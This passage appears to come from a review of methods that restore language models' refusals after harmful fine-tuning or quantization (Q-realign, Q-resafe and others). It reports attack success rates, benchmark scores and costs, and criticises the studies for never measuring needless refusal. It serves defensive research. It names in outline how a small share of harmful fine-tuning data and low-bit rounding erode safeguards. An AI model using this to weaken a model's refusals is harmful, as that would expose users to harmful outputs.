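The second expression gets smaller as the activation moves further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the original chat model would refuse. The calibration set contains 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless samples, but no written refusals.

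In the main test, a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Quantizing to 8 bits with this method had the following effects:

| Model | Attack success, fine-tuned (%) | Attack success, repaired (%) | MMLU, fine-tuned (%) | MMLU, repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

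Rounding only Llama's weights to 4 bits gave an attack success rate of 13.6% and an MMLU score of 45.4%. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lowered attack success to 2.9%, but MMLU fell to 28.4%, close to guessing. Tan and colleagues rightly discount the lower attack success because the model's answers had become less coherent.

They also varied the share of harmful requests in the calibration set. Reducing it from three quarters to a half raised attack success from 8.7% to 15.8%. With harmful requests alone, the model stopped writing sensible text. These results don't show whether adding refusals to an ordinary calibration set would help. The special objective moves activations on harmful requests away from the fine-tuned model's values, whereas GPTQ would try to reproduce those values.

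The study does not test for needless refusal, a serious gap for a method that pushes activations towards refusal. The 50 harmless samples may not stop the model from refusing harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

### Repairing a model after quantization

Chen and colleagues repair refusals once quantization is finished. Their patch, Q-resafe, works as follows:

1. Give the same prompts to the original and quantized models. Treat the original's answer, y₊, as preferred and the quantized model's answer, y₋, as rejected.
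2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the model's prediction loss and taking the absolute value. Mark the 60% with the highest average scores as critical for safety.
3. Train the quantized model to favour the preferred answers, changing only the marked weights and rounding the changes to the model's number format.
4. Score the weights again every 1,000 steps, because the most important ones can change during training.

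The training minimizes the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO),

−log σ( β log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] ),

where π is the probability the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before the patch, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. People don't have to label any answers.

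With prompts from ordinary conversations, the patched 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 1.8% of harmful requests, compared with 16.9% to 42.5% for the three quantization methods that fine-tune on such conversations. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, the rate was 10.1% with the patch and 20.7% to 39.1% with the other methods. All these models received the same system prompt, so these comparisons are fairer than one with the original Llama's 0.3%. The patched Llama's rate rose to 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. The patch also reduced attack success from 23.9% to 5.5% with NF4, which uses no calibration text, so it can repair losses that calibration didn't cause.

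Two comparisons suggest that the choice of weights matters less than the preference training. Updating every weight gave 1.6%, slightly better than updating 60% of them, while updating only 20% gave 13.9%. Ordinary DPO, without weight selection, did as well as the patch on models quantized with LLM-QAT (1.5% against 1.6%) and QLoRA (2.4% for both). Selecting weights mainly saved time, since the patch took 1.2 GPU-hours, compared with 9.6 and 3.8 for ordinary DPO. Sixty percent of the weights is also far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues found to be specific to refusal.

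The patched Llama scored 7.14 out of 10 on MT-Bench, above the original's 6.65. A repair alone shouldn't make a 4-bit model better than its source, so the extra training on conversations probably improved its answers. On AlpacaEval, another test of ordinary instructions, the patched model scored 69.7%, below the original's 71.4%. Chen and colleagues did not measure needless refusal.

They also tried a version without training, which keeps the critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. Across six sampling settings, the success rate of attacks on Llama stayed within 1.3 points of the unquantized model's, much closer than with AWQ. But they don't state how many weights stayed at 16 bits. If it was their usual 60%, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose most of the memory savings of 4-bit quantization.

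### Costs and missing tests

The methods differ in what they require and in how well their developers tested them:

| Method | What it needs | Computing time, 7B or 8B model | Tested under compression | Needless refusal measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' training | 800 safety examples | about 22 minutes, several GPUs | 4-bit | no |
| Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's training | 1,000 pairs of answers and 1,000 harmless examples | not stated | no | yes |
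| contrastive alignment loss | base model, 128 WikiText samples | 26 minutes, one A100 | 4-bit weights and activations | no |
| Q-realign | boundaries from the chat model, 150 harmful and 50 harmless samples | about 40 minutes, one RTX 4090 | mainly 8-bit | no |
| Q-resafe | original model, prompts | 1.2 GPU-hours | 2-bit to 8-bit | no |

All these results come from the methods' own developers. We can't use the attack success rates to rank the methods, because the models, requests and judges differ. A direct comparison would have to include ordinary safety training, which accounted for most of the gain in Liu and colleagues' tests and did as well as the patch in Chen and colleagues' tests.

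The models are also old. Chen and colleagues used only Llama 2 and the first Gemma. The newest model in any of the five studies is Qwen3-4B, from 2025, which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko included but did not compress. The largest model has 13 billion weights. None of the five studies tested whether its method preserves refusals when ordinary pruning removes a large share of a model's weights.
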